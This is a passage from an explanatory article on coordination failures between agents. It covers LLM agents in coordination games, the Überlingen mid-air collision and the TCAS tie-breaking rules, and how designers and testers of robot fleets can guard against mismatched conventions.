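The same caution lowers scores when agents have time to learn. In the ten-round signalling game, Grok averaged 96 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 83 without the principles, because players who found a convention in the early rounds could use it in the later ones. With the principles, both models took the safe action in every round and scored exactly 50. Hayler and colleagues call this under-coordination and prefer it to relying on brittle conventions. That preference makes sense when a mismatch would have severe consequences, but less so in this game, where a wrong guess loses 10 points.

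The principles can also lead agents to discard a convention they share. In the version of Tiny Hanabi with two equal conventions, the first player holds card 1 or 2 and signals it by choosing A or C. The players score 10 if they agree on the convention, and the safe action B scores 8. Programs by different models averaged 9.5 because nearly all paired A with 1 and C with 2. With the principles, they averaged 7.1, less than the 8 they would have scored by always choosing B.

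Where the principles suited the game, they were more reliable than examples. When Hayler and colleagues showed the models successful play from three other games before Cat and Dog, the twelve pairings of different models averaged about 4.8, but one still averaged −1. With the handwritten principles, all of them scored 5 in every game. The principles also helped in a game where one lever was worth 1.01 and another, marked with a big red arrow, was worth slightly less. Without them, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote programs that followed the arrow in all six of its runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. With the principles, the models consistently chose the higher payoff.

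Hayler and colleagues also had a language model repeatedly rewrite the principles and kept the versions with the best cross-play scores. The resulting text was about two-thirds shorter. Its advice is to prefer actions that would still be reasonable under several plausible interpretations by the partner. It worked better than the handwritten version for Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent and modestly improved cross-play between other models. Neither text raised scores in a simplified Hanabi, where one model might assume that a hinted card was safe to play when its partner had not meant that.

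All the penalties in these experiments are points in games, so the failure rates don't estimate how often deployed systems would crash. A model that risks losing 1,000 points may act differently when its choice controls a vehicle and could hurt someone. The prompts also state every payoff exactly, which is rare in real situations. Because Hayler and colleagues kept the penalty fixed within each game, their results don't show whether models signal less when the penalty for a wrong guess is larger. If a wrong guess in Cat and Dog lost 990 points instead of 10, signalling would be better than removing the wall only above a match probability of 99.5%.

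### Copies that must match or differ

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how well copies of a model choose matching actions with how well they choose different ones. The researchers ran about 53,000 one-shot games with 13 models and told each model that the other players were running the same model. Two were commercial systems, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and the other eleven were open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. The researchers rotated the action labels so that a habit of taking the first option would not look like coordination.

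A score of 0 means the players did as well as in the game's worst symmetric equilibrium, which in a pure matching game is usually the one where both choose at random. A score of 1 is the best joint outcome and −1 the worst. Copies generally did well when they had to match, and two of the open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, came close to the commercial ones.

When the players had to choose different actions, several open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5, because the habits that helped them match made them worse than chance at differing. In a game with two actions that pays 1 for different choices and 0 for the same choice, a score of −0.5 would mean that the copies differ only a quarter of the time, whereas two fair coins differ half the time.

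Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored well above 0 when two copies had to choose different actions. Two copies that choose independently with the same probabilities cannot score above 0 in the two-action game, because their best shared strategy is to flip a fair coin, which scores 0. The commercial models must therefore have used some difference between the copies, perhaps that the experiment assigned one to be Player 1 and the other Player 2.

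Among the open-weight models, size did not predict success. These models did much worse in games between two teams, with four to six agents in all. In a coordination game with two actions, the two best models scored only 0.13, and one of them, Gemma 4 e4B, fell to −0.12 when the game had three actions. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that it is harder to predict how several team-mates will divide among the options than to predict what one partner will do. They left the two commercial models out of the team games because of the cost, so we don't know whether those models would have done better.

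## What have real vehicle collisions shown about rules for equal options?

Two aircraft approaching each other at the same height can avoid a collision if one climbs and the other descends, and it usually matters little which does which. If both climb or both descend, they may still collide. This is the corridor problem with no doorway to wait in, because an airliner cannot stop. Unlike the robots, the aircraft can exchange messages, and a ground controller can talk to both.

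### How TCAS makes the instructions complementary

Most airliners carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which works independently of ground controllers. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, radio devices that reply with the aircraft's altitude. At cruising height, it warns the pilots of traffic about 48 seconds before the closest approach. If the danger remains at about 35 seconds, it issues a *resolution advisory*, such as a spoken instruction to climb or descend. The system's designers assume the pilot will start to respond within five seconds.

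Each TCAS unit calculates how much vertical separation it would gain by climbing and by descending. It selects the direction that avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if that gives enough separation. When the aircraft are almost level, two units working separately could easily select the same direction, just as two robots with separate sensors could calculate different answers about which side of a corridor is better.

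The units prevent this by exchanging messages. A unit that has chosen to climb sends a message that restricts the other to descending. Usually one unit detects the threat slightly earlier, and the other receives its message and takes the opposite direction. If both choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, the unit with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. Each aircraft has its own address, so the addresses distinguish the units just as the numbers 1 and 2 could distinguish two copies of a program. Making the lower address reverse would work equally well, as long as every unit used that rule.

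Safety studies estimated that TCAS would cut the number of near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, although it would also cause a few. The estimate assumes that pilots follow its instructions.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the final minute from flight recorders, radio recordings and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

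The aircraft were approaching at right angles, both at 36,000 feet. The Boeing was perhaps only 25 to 50 feet lower, so TCAS instructed the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller tells crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | TCAS instructs "climb" as the pilot begins to descend | TCAS instructs "descend" and the pilot obeys |
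| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS instructs a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 8 | TCAS instructs a faster climb | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official role on this flight and was sitting behind the pilots, pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction to descend, which ended the discussion. The BFU thinks the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

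Either source of instructions could have kept the aircraft apart. The controller had given the Boeing no new instruction, so if both crews had followed only the controller, the Boeing would have stayed level. The Tupolev descended about 1,100 feet before the paths crossed, and would have passed that far below it. The four combinations are:

| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing follows the controller and stays level |
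|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs** | Aircraft separate | Aircraft separate |
| **Tupolev follows the controller and descends** | Collision | Aircraft separate |

The controller's choice of aircraft was also reasonable, because the Tupolev was due to descend to 35,000 feet later on its route. But he gave the instruction too late to maintain the required separation, and he didn't know that TCAS was about to tell the Boeing's crew to descend as well.

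### Which instruction had priority?

The two crews had been trained differently. The Boeing's operator based its TCAS training on American guidance, which the BFU considered clear, and its pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator. The Tupolev's operator had no simulator with TCAS. According to its flight manual, the most important ways to avoid a collision were obeying controllers and keeping a visual lookout, and TCAS was an additional aid, but the manual also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory.

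The manufacturer's guide contributed to the confusion by calling TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. The designers meant a last defence that overrides air traffic control once it has failed, but the word can also mean something to use only when the main system is unavailable. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets international standards, warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory, but only in a mainly technical document. Its operating procedures left pilots free to use their own judgement.

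A Russian right-of-way rule provided a third way to assign the directions. Under this rule, a pilot who sees another aircraft on the left at the same height descends, and one who sees it on the right climbs. The Boeing was on the Tupolev's left, so the rule would have sent the Tupolev down and the Boeing up, the reverse of the TCAS instructions. Either system keeps aircraft apart if both pilots follow it, but a pilot following one could collide with a pilot following the other. The BFU does not claim that the Tupolev's crew was applying the Russian rule.

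The Boeing's crew did what their training required, and the BFU found that they had reacted correctly, but this could not protect them from a crew following a different source of instructions. Obeying the instruction to descend faster even made matters worse, because it reduced the height difference between the aircraft.

A rule that the controller always has priority would have prevented this collision, but there are good reasons to prefer TCAS in the last half-minute. TCAS recalculates the danger every second, whereas the controller's radar picture updated every 12 seconds. It also gives both aircraft coordinated instructions at almost the same time, while a controller has to speak to one crew after another. And TCAS issues an advisory only if normal separation has already failed.

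### What else went wrong

Unclear priority was only one of the causes. The BFU found that the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew manoeuvred against the TCAS advisory. It listed the inconsistent rules among the systemic causes, along with the staffing of the Zurich control centre, which was responsible for both aircraft.

One controller was working alone while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. He was covering two workstations with separate radio frequencies, and a delayed Airbus approaching another airport took up much of his attention. Maintenance work had cut the direct telephone lines and disabled a visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their radar and tried eleven times to call Zurich, but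 could not get through.

The controller also missed the Boeing crew's report that they were descending. The start was unintelligible because both pilots transmitted at once, and during the rest the Airbus crew was calling him on the other frequency. He also had no working link to display TCAS advisories automatically. Skyguide, the Swiss company that ran the centre, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

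### The earlier near miss over Japan

In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided in the same way. A controller confused their flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend when he meant a DC-10. TCAS instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller and the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The 747 dived suddenly and passed just below the DC-10. The dive injured many people on the 747, but nobody died.

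The Japanese controller named the wrong aircraft by mistake, while the controller at Überlingen named the one he intended. A firm rule to follow TCAS would have protected the passengers in both cases. The last-second escape over Japan also depended on the pilots seeing each other in daylight. At Überlingen it was dark, and the aircraft were closing at more than 360 metres per second, which the BFU considered too fast for either crew to avoid the other by sight.

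### What changed in the rules and the software

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS advisories whatever a controller tells them, unless doing so would be too dangerous. In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to an advisory, and it asked ICAO to develop a way to send advisories to controllers automatically. ICAO's procedures now tell pilots to follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

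The software changed more slowly. The version on both aircraft, 7.0, could reverse its advisories if a pilot maneuvered against them. At Überlingen, a reversal would have sent the Boeing up and let the Tupolev continue down. But the designers had restricted reversals to stop the system from changing direction too often. One condition was that the aircraft being sent up already had to be more than 100 feet above the other. The condition was never met, because the two aircraft were descending at nearly the same rate and stayed less than 100 feet apart. The matching descents that made a reversal necessary also prevented it.

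Standards bodies approved version 7.1 of TCAS II in 2008. It can recognise two aircraft that are climbing or descending together and reverse the advisories. *TCAS II version 7.1* describes a second problem that EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic agency, had found in the old version. The advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" always required pilots to reduce their rate of climb or descent, but the wording didn't specify the direction, and some pilots increased their rate. The new version replaces this advisory with "Level off, level off". Aircraft that must carry TCAS II in European airspace now need version 7.1.

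### Deadlock and collision on the road

Cars also meet where either could go first. Hayler and colleagues note that Waymo's automated cars have had tie-breaking problems. They expect language models that fail at such ties in simulation to fail in similar ways if used to write driving software. This suggests that ties are a practical problem on real roads, but it does not show how often they cause crashes.

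A failed tie-break can produce a deadlock, in which both cars wait, or a collision, in which both go. Measures that prevent one can make the other more likely. Suppose two automated cars face each other across a passage wide enough for one, and each independently starts to move with probability p each second. A higher p shortens the average wait until at least one moves, which is 1/(2p − p²) seconds, but raises the chance that both move in that second, which is p/(2 − p).

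With p = 0.1, the wait averages about 5 seconds and both cars enter together about 5% of the time. With p = 0.01, they enter together only 0.5% of the time, but the wait averages 50 seconds. The longer wait is worth it at L = 990, where the robots can tolerate a mismatch in 0.8% of meetings. Counting only collisions would make the second setting look ten times better, but that setting also holds up the drivers behind for ten times as long.

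The trade-off largely disappears if each car can see the other start and brake in time. When both move, they stop, back up and try again, so a mismatch only adds delay. The best setting is then p = 0.5, which gets exactly one car moving after two attempts on average. Most road vehicles fall between these extremes, because they can see each other but cannot always stop.

### Planners that infer which side the other will take

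A robot can also choose a side based on what it sees. In 2020, Peters and colleagues proposed a planner that does this for robots moving among people. It treats each way of passing as a separate equilibrium, estimates from people's movements which one they are aiming for, and plans the robot's path to match. In their simulations, the robot predicted where people would go more accurately, and outcomes improved for everyone involved.

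In the running game, a robot should go ahead when the odds of matching are at least (2 + L) to 8, the break-even match probability expressed as odds. Suppose the robot starts with no idea which side its partner will take, then sees the partner drift slightly to the left. If that drift is three times as likely from a partner that intends to keep left as from one that intends to keep right, the odds of "left" rise from 1:1 to 3:1. Each further independent observation of this kind triples the odds.

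- At L = 90 the robot needs odds of 11.5:1, so three observations are enough.
- At L = 990 it needs 124:1, so it takes five.

If a crash is eleven times worse, the robot therefore needs only two more observations, far fewer than the hundreds of past meetings it would need to judge its partner from a track record. But successive observations of a partner are rarely independent. Five camera frames of the same small swerve may contain little more information than one, and a robot that counts them separately will be overconfident.

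If the partner is also watching the robot and both adapt at the same speed, they can switch sides together and block each other again. Random coin tosses can break this symmetry, as they can between identical processors. If each robot switches sides with probability 1/2 whenever they are in conflict, the risk falls within the limit for L = 990 after seven steps.

Two robots moving at walking pace may have time for seven adjustments. Pilots who took five seconds over each of seven adjustments would use up all 35 seconds between a TCAS advisory and the closest approach. TCAS uses messages and address numbers to break the tie before either pilot has to maneuver.

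## How should a system of agents be designed against severe miscoordination?

TCAS keeps aircraft apart because its designers decided in advance how any two units would break a tie. The designer of the corridor robots can choose from several measures, which differ mainly in what the robots must share before they meet.

| Measure | What the robots must share | Payoff when it works |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed convention | A rule, and a common meaning for "left" | 10 |
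| Tie-breaking by identity or role | Identities both can see, and a rule that ranks them | 10 |
| Shared random signal | The signal, and a rule for reading it | 10 |
| One robot commits first | A clear view, time to react, and an understanding of who leads | 10 |
| Safe default | Nothing | 2 |
| Making a mismatch less harmful | Nothing | 10 for a match, a smaller loss for a mismatch |

### How each measure can fail

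With a fixed convention such as "keep left", the robots need no messages and very little sensing. The convention fails if one robot has not adopted it, or if something forces an exception that only one robot recognises.

Tie-breaking by identity suits cases where the robots must choose different options, such as "east" and "west". For example, the robot with the lower serial number could take the west wall. Serial numbers should assign walls rather than turns, because sending one robot through while the other waits in the doorway earns only 2.

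Serial numbers are a more reliable way to assign roles than each robot's own measurements, because both robots read the same two numbers. In *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated two vehicles meeting in a narrow passage, where one has to pull into a side path. One of their rules gave right of way to the vehicle nearer the contested stretch. When both vehicles used it, they succeeded in 76 of 100 runs. They failed when they were almost equally near, because noise and delay made them disagree about which was nearer.

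A permanent leader removes that disagreement but makes the follower depend on the leader. In another simulation, Qi and colleagues had two robot arms sort cubes across a table. With a fixed leader and follower, the arms finished the task in 11 of 20 trials. The follower had to give way even when it was better placed to proceed, and it kept waiting if the leader was delayed.

A lamp that shows red or blue at random could serve as a shared signal for two robots, with red meaning left and blue meaning right. This does no better than a fixed rule, but it is fairer if their owners prefer different sides. A robot that misses the signal should wait if a crash would be severe.

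If one robot visibly commits to a side early, the other can follow. This works even with a partner that has no convention, if it is watching. But both robots might commit at once, or both might wait to see what the other does, so they still need a way to decide which one leads.

Waiting by default works with every partner, but gives up 8 points per meeting. Two waiting robots must also move eventually, and then they face the original choice again.

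Padding or a lower speed limit reduces L for every robot, including ones that follow no rule, but it may also lead to more crashes. Suppose the robots match 98% of the time. At L = 990 they should wait, so they never crash. If padding cuts L to 90, they should go ahead, because doing so averages 8.0, but they then crash in 2% of meetings. An owner who counted only crashes would think the padding had made things worse, although it raised the average payoff from 2 to 8. One-way gates that open only for a robot keeping left avoid this trade-off, because they remove option B.

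### A convention that robots follow 99% of the time

Suppose each robot keeps left with probability 0.99 and otherwise keeps right by mistake, and the two robots' mistakes are independent. They mismatch if exactly one of them errs, which has probability 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198. Following the convention therefore averages

0.9802 × 10 − 0.0198 × L = 9.802 − 0.0198L.

This is better than waiting only if L is below about 394. For five robots that must all match, the limit falls to about 153.

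Each robot has to count its own mistakes as well as its partner's. A robot that assumes it never errs calculates a mismatch rate of only 1% and goes ahead whenever L is below 790. At L = 600, it expects an average payoff of 3.9, but the true average is −2.1.

A cap on the chance of disaster can change the answer. A cap of 1 in 1,000 rules out going ahead at every L, even at L = 1, where the convention averages 9.8. Each robot would have to follow the convention about 99.95% of the time to meet this cap. A cap of 1 in 50 just permits going ahead, so the decision still depends on expected value and the limit stays at 394.

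The robots' mistakes may also be related. If ρ is the correlation between them, the mismatch rate is 0.0198 × (1 − ρ).

| How the two robots' mistakes are related | Mismatch rate | Largest L for going ahead | Meets a cap of 1 in 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never happen together | 2% | 390 | No |
| Independent | 1.98% | 394 | No |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.99% | 798 | No |
| Correlation of 0.95 | 0.099% | about 8,070 | Yes |
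| Always happen together | 0 | No limit | Yes |

A mistake is harmless here if both robots make it, because two robots that both wrongly keep right still pass each other. A faulty software update that reverses both robots' sense of left and right has this effect. A magnetic fault that pulls both robots towards the same wall stops them from passing each other, because only one of them then breaks the convention.

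Correlation is more dangerous when the designer relies on a backup. Suppose an emergency brake stops 99% of mismatches before the crash, leaving both robots with a payoff of 2. If the brake fails independently of the mistakes, crashes happen in about 1 in 5,000 meetings, and the limit on L rises from 394 to about 39,600. But if the dust that hides the lane markings also blinds the brake's sensor, and the brake therefore fails in half of all mismatches, the limit is about 790 and the crash rate is 1%, which exceeds the cap.

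Mistakes can also cluster across a fleet. If 1,000 pairs of robots meet each day, with one robot in each pair from each of two firms, independent mistakes would cause about 20 crashes every day. If instead each firm has a 1% chance per day of a bad update that reverses all its robots at once, the average is still about 20 crashes a day, but no pairs crash on 98% of days and all 1,000 crash on the rest. A cap on the chance of any crash in a day therefore favours the fleet with clustered mistakes, while a cap on the chance of 100 or more crashes in a day favours the fleet with independent ones.

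### The designers' own coordination problem

A convention moves the choice from the robots to the people who build them. If two firms each choose a side for their robots without consulting each other, they face the same problem the robots did, because their shared wish to avoid crashes does not determine which side to pick.

If each firm chooses at random, the two fleets do as badly on average as robots that toss coins at every meeting. But the fleets either never crash into each other or crash every time they meet until somebody intervenes.

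Unlike the robots, the firms have time to talk, and one agreement covers all later meetings between their robots. The firms can also keep most of their designs separate and agree only on what robots do where a mismatch would be worst.

Agreeing on a rule may not be enough if applying it takes judgement. Suppose both firms adopt "keep left, but keep right during an evacuation". An alarm sounds, which is four times as likely during an evacuation as at other times. One firm's robots start with a 10% probability of an evacuation and raise it to 31%, so they keep left. The other firm's robots start at 30%, raise it to 63%, and keep right. The robots crash even though they have the same goal, the same rule and the same evidence. The firms therefore also need to agree on the starting probability, or on a formula that computes it from data all the robots can see.

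Designers who prefer different outcomes have a harder problem. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues trained agents for a repeated game in a 2021 working draft, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*. The two agents get 4 and 1 if both choose the first option, 2 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. Some agents learned to maximise the total payoff, while others also tried to avoid inequality. Agents with the same goal coordinated well even across separate training runs, but agents with different goals both got 0 when paired. In this small game, designers could avoid most of the loss by agreeing on what counts as a good outcome, without sharing their agents.

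Stastny and colleagues also describe a way for agents to coordinate by exchanging messages. Each agent announces the options it would accept. If the lists overlap, both play an option drawn at random from the overlap, and otherwise each plays its own default. When the agents have identical interests, accepting every option is never worse than insisting on one, and a single flexible agent is enough to guarantee a match. When their interests differ, a flexible agent can lose out to one that insists. If both accept either option, the first agent averages 3 and the second 1.5. If the first insists on its favourite and the second stays flexible, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1, but if both insist, neither gets anything.

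The same trade-off appears with agents that adapt during play. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) built agents that try a different standard of fairness when they detect that their partner is using one. These agents failed to coordinate only if they had no acceptable standard in common, but a stubborn partner could still exploit them.

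If two agents flip a shared coin to choose between an option with payoffs of 3 and 2 and one with payoffs of 2 and 3, each gets 2.5 on average, which Stastny and colleagues consider the most reasonable solution. But if the payoffs are 4 and 1 or 2 and 2, the coin gives the agents averages of 3 and 1.5. This neither maximises the total nor treats the agents equally, so their designers may disagree about whether to use the coin.

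### Setting the rule and meeting robots outside it

Whoever controls the space where robots meet is in a good position to choose the rule. A warehouse owner can require every robot in the building to keep left, whatever its make. In public places, a regulator or a standards body makes the choice. Choosing takes little expertise, because keeping left and keeping right work equally well. The choice is easiest before firms have deployed many robots, since afterwards only some firms would have to pay to change their fleets.

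Some robots will not follow the rule at first. Suppose a share a of all robots reliably keep left and the rest toss a coin. A robot that keeps left then mismatches with probability (1 − a)/2. Going ahead is worthwhile only if a is at least 84% at L = 90, or 98.4% at L = 990. If the rest always keep right instead, a must be at least 92% or 99.2%, respectively. Below these levels, robots that have adopted the rule should still wait, so they gain nothing from it.

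A visible mark on robots that follow the rule would make adoption worthwhile from the first two robots onwards, because marked robots could pass each other at full speed and wait only for unmarked ones. The mark must be accurate, though, since a robot that carries a current mark but runs an old version of the rule is more dangerous than one with no mark.

Changing an existing rule carries a similar risk. When half of the robots have switched from left to right, half of all random meetings are mismatches. The owner can avoid this by first switching every robot from "keep left" to "wait", and then, once no robot still keeps left, from "wait" to "keep right". A robot that keeps left then never meets one that keeps right, and the system loses at most 8 points per meeting during the change.

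### Letting the encounter decide

Qi and colleagues propose an alternative to fixing a side in advance. In their *opinion-guided* method, each robot keeps a number z, called its opinion, which is positive if it leans towards one action and negative if it leans towards the other. It estimates its partner's opinion from the way the partner moves. In the simplest version, the first robot's opinion changes at the rate

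−d·z₁ + ρ·tanh(κ(z₁ + γz₂)).

The first term pulls the opinion back to zero. The second pushes it towards a choice that fits the partner's, and the S-shaped function tanh limits this push. The constant γ is +1 if the robots must match and −1 if they must differ. When ρ is larger than d/(2κ), indecision is unstable, so a slight lean grows until the opinions settle on a compatible pair. If the partner has already committed to a side, the robot's opinion adjusts to fit.

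In the simulated passage, vehicles committed to incompatible solutions failed in all 100 runs. A committed vehicle paired with one using the nearest-first rule succeeded 48% to 65% of the time. Every pairing with at least one opinion-guided vehicle succeeded in every run, for a total of 700 successes across seven pairings. That would be enough evidence to go ahead at L = 990 if real partners behaved like the simulated ones. The two robot arms also finished all 20 trials when guided by opinions.

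The symmetry argument still applies to this method. If two robots must match but start with exactly opposite opinions, the terms inside tanh cancel and both opinions fade to zero. Real sensors are noisy enough to upset this balance, but the closer the robots are to it, the longer they take to settle. The proof that the method works assumes that the robots have reserved enough time, but Lamport's argument suggests that no fixed deadline can ensure this.

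The robots still need some shared knowledge. Qi and colleagues assume that both know which joint actions are acceptable and how each should respond to the other's leaning, knowledge they compare to traffic conventions. If one robot represents its move as "left" and tries to match, while the other represents its move as "west" and tries to differ, they will coordinate only if each translates the other's movement correctly. The guarantee covers only two agents with a two-way choice, and the partner must be willing to play its part in some acceptable joint action. The method cannot help at a blind corner, where neither robot can see the other move. It looks more promising than a rigid priority rule for robots that can see each other and have time to adjust, but so far it has been tested only in simulation.

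### Shared principles instead of a shared side

The coordination-friendly definitions that Hayler and colleagues propose for language models also do not specify which side to take. A robot that followed their handwritten text would reject both "keep left" and "keep right" as arbitrary, and would wait. It would receive a payoff of 2 whether or not its partner had the same text. Partial adoption is therefore much less dangerous than it is with a fixed convention.

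Taken literally, however, the handwritten text also excludes useful conventions. Keeping left on a public road is arbitrary, but a driver who ignored the rule for that reason would cause crashes. Agents following the text have to judge whether a convention is "arbitrary or essential", and a traffic rule is both. A better text would exempt conventions that the designers have published. Developers could then maintain a short public list of conventions for common dangerous situations and rely on the principles elsewhere.

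Hayler and colleagues assume that independent developers can agree on one text, but reaching that agreement is a milder form of the designers' original coordination problem. Agents also have to apply the text well. The programs that models wrote changed in response to it but rarely handled unusual cases, and the handwritten version narrowed the gap between self-play and cross-play in only two of the games. A prompt is therefore too weak to be the only protection against a severe mismatch.

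### Testing and reporting

Because self-play cannot reveal a clash of conventions, testers need to pair every version with every other version it could meet, including old versions still in use, and try each agent in both roles. Ten versions make 55 pairings, counting each version with itself. To show with 95% confidence that a pairing crashes less than once in 1,000 meetings, testers need about 3,000 meetings without a crash, or roughly 165,000 for all 55 pairings. Most of these meetings will have to be simulated, and each version that an owner retires reduces the number needed.

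Testers should also rename, reorder and translate the options without changing the payoffs. If an agent's choices change, it is relying on wording that its partner may not see. Hayler and colleagues translated Cat and Dog into German to imitate two agents reading the same website in different languages. Qwen3-14B usually removed the wall in the English version, but in the German version it more often ended the game for a reward of 1. Testers can do the same with robots by describing a corridor as "left and right" to one and "east and west" to the other. They can check for correlated mistakes by giving both robots the same faulty map, or by covering their cameras and brake sensors with the same dust.

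The average score can hide the failures that matter most. In an example from Hayler and colleagues, one pair of agents always scores 8 and another scores 10 in 80% of games and 0 in the rest, so both average 8. In the corridor at L = 394, always waiting and following the 99% convention both average about 2, but only the convention ever causes a crash.

A report on each pairing should therefore give the number of meetings, the number of mismatches, the mean loss, and the worst loss. If there were no mismatches, it should give the highest mismatch rate that the test could not rule out. It should also list crashes and delays separately, rather than combining them into one failure rate as was done for Brittle Bridge.
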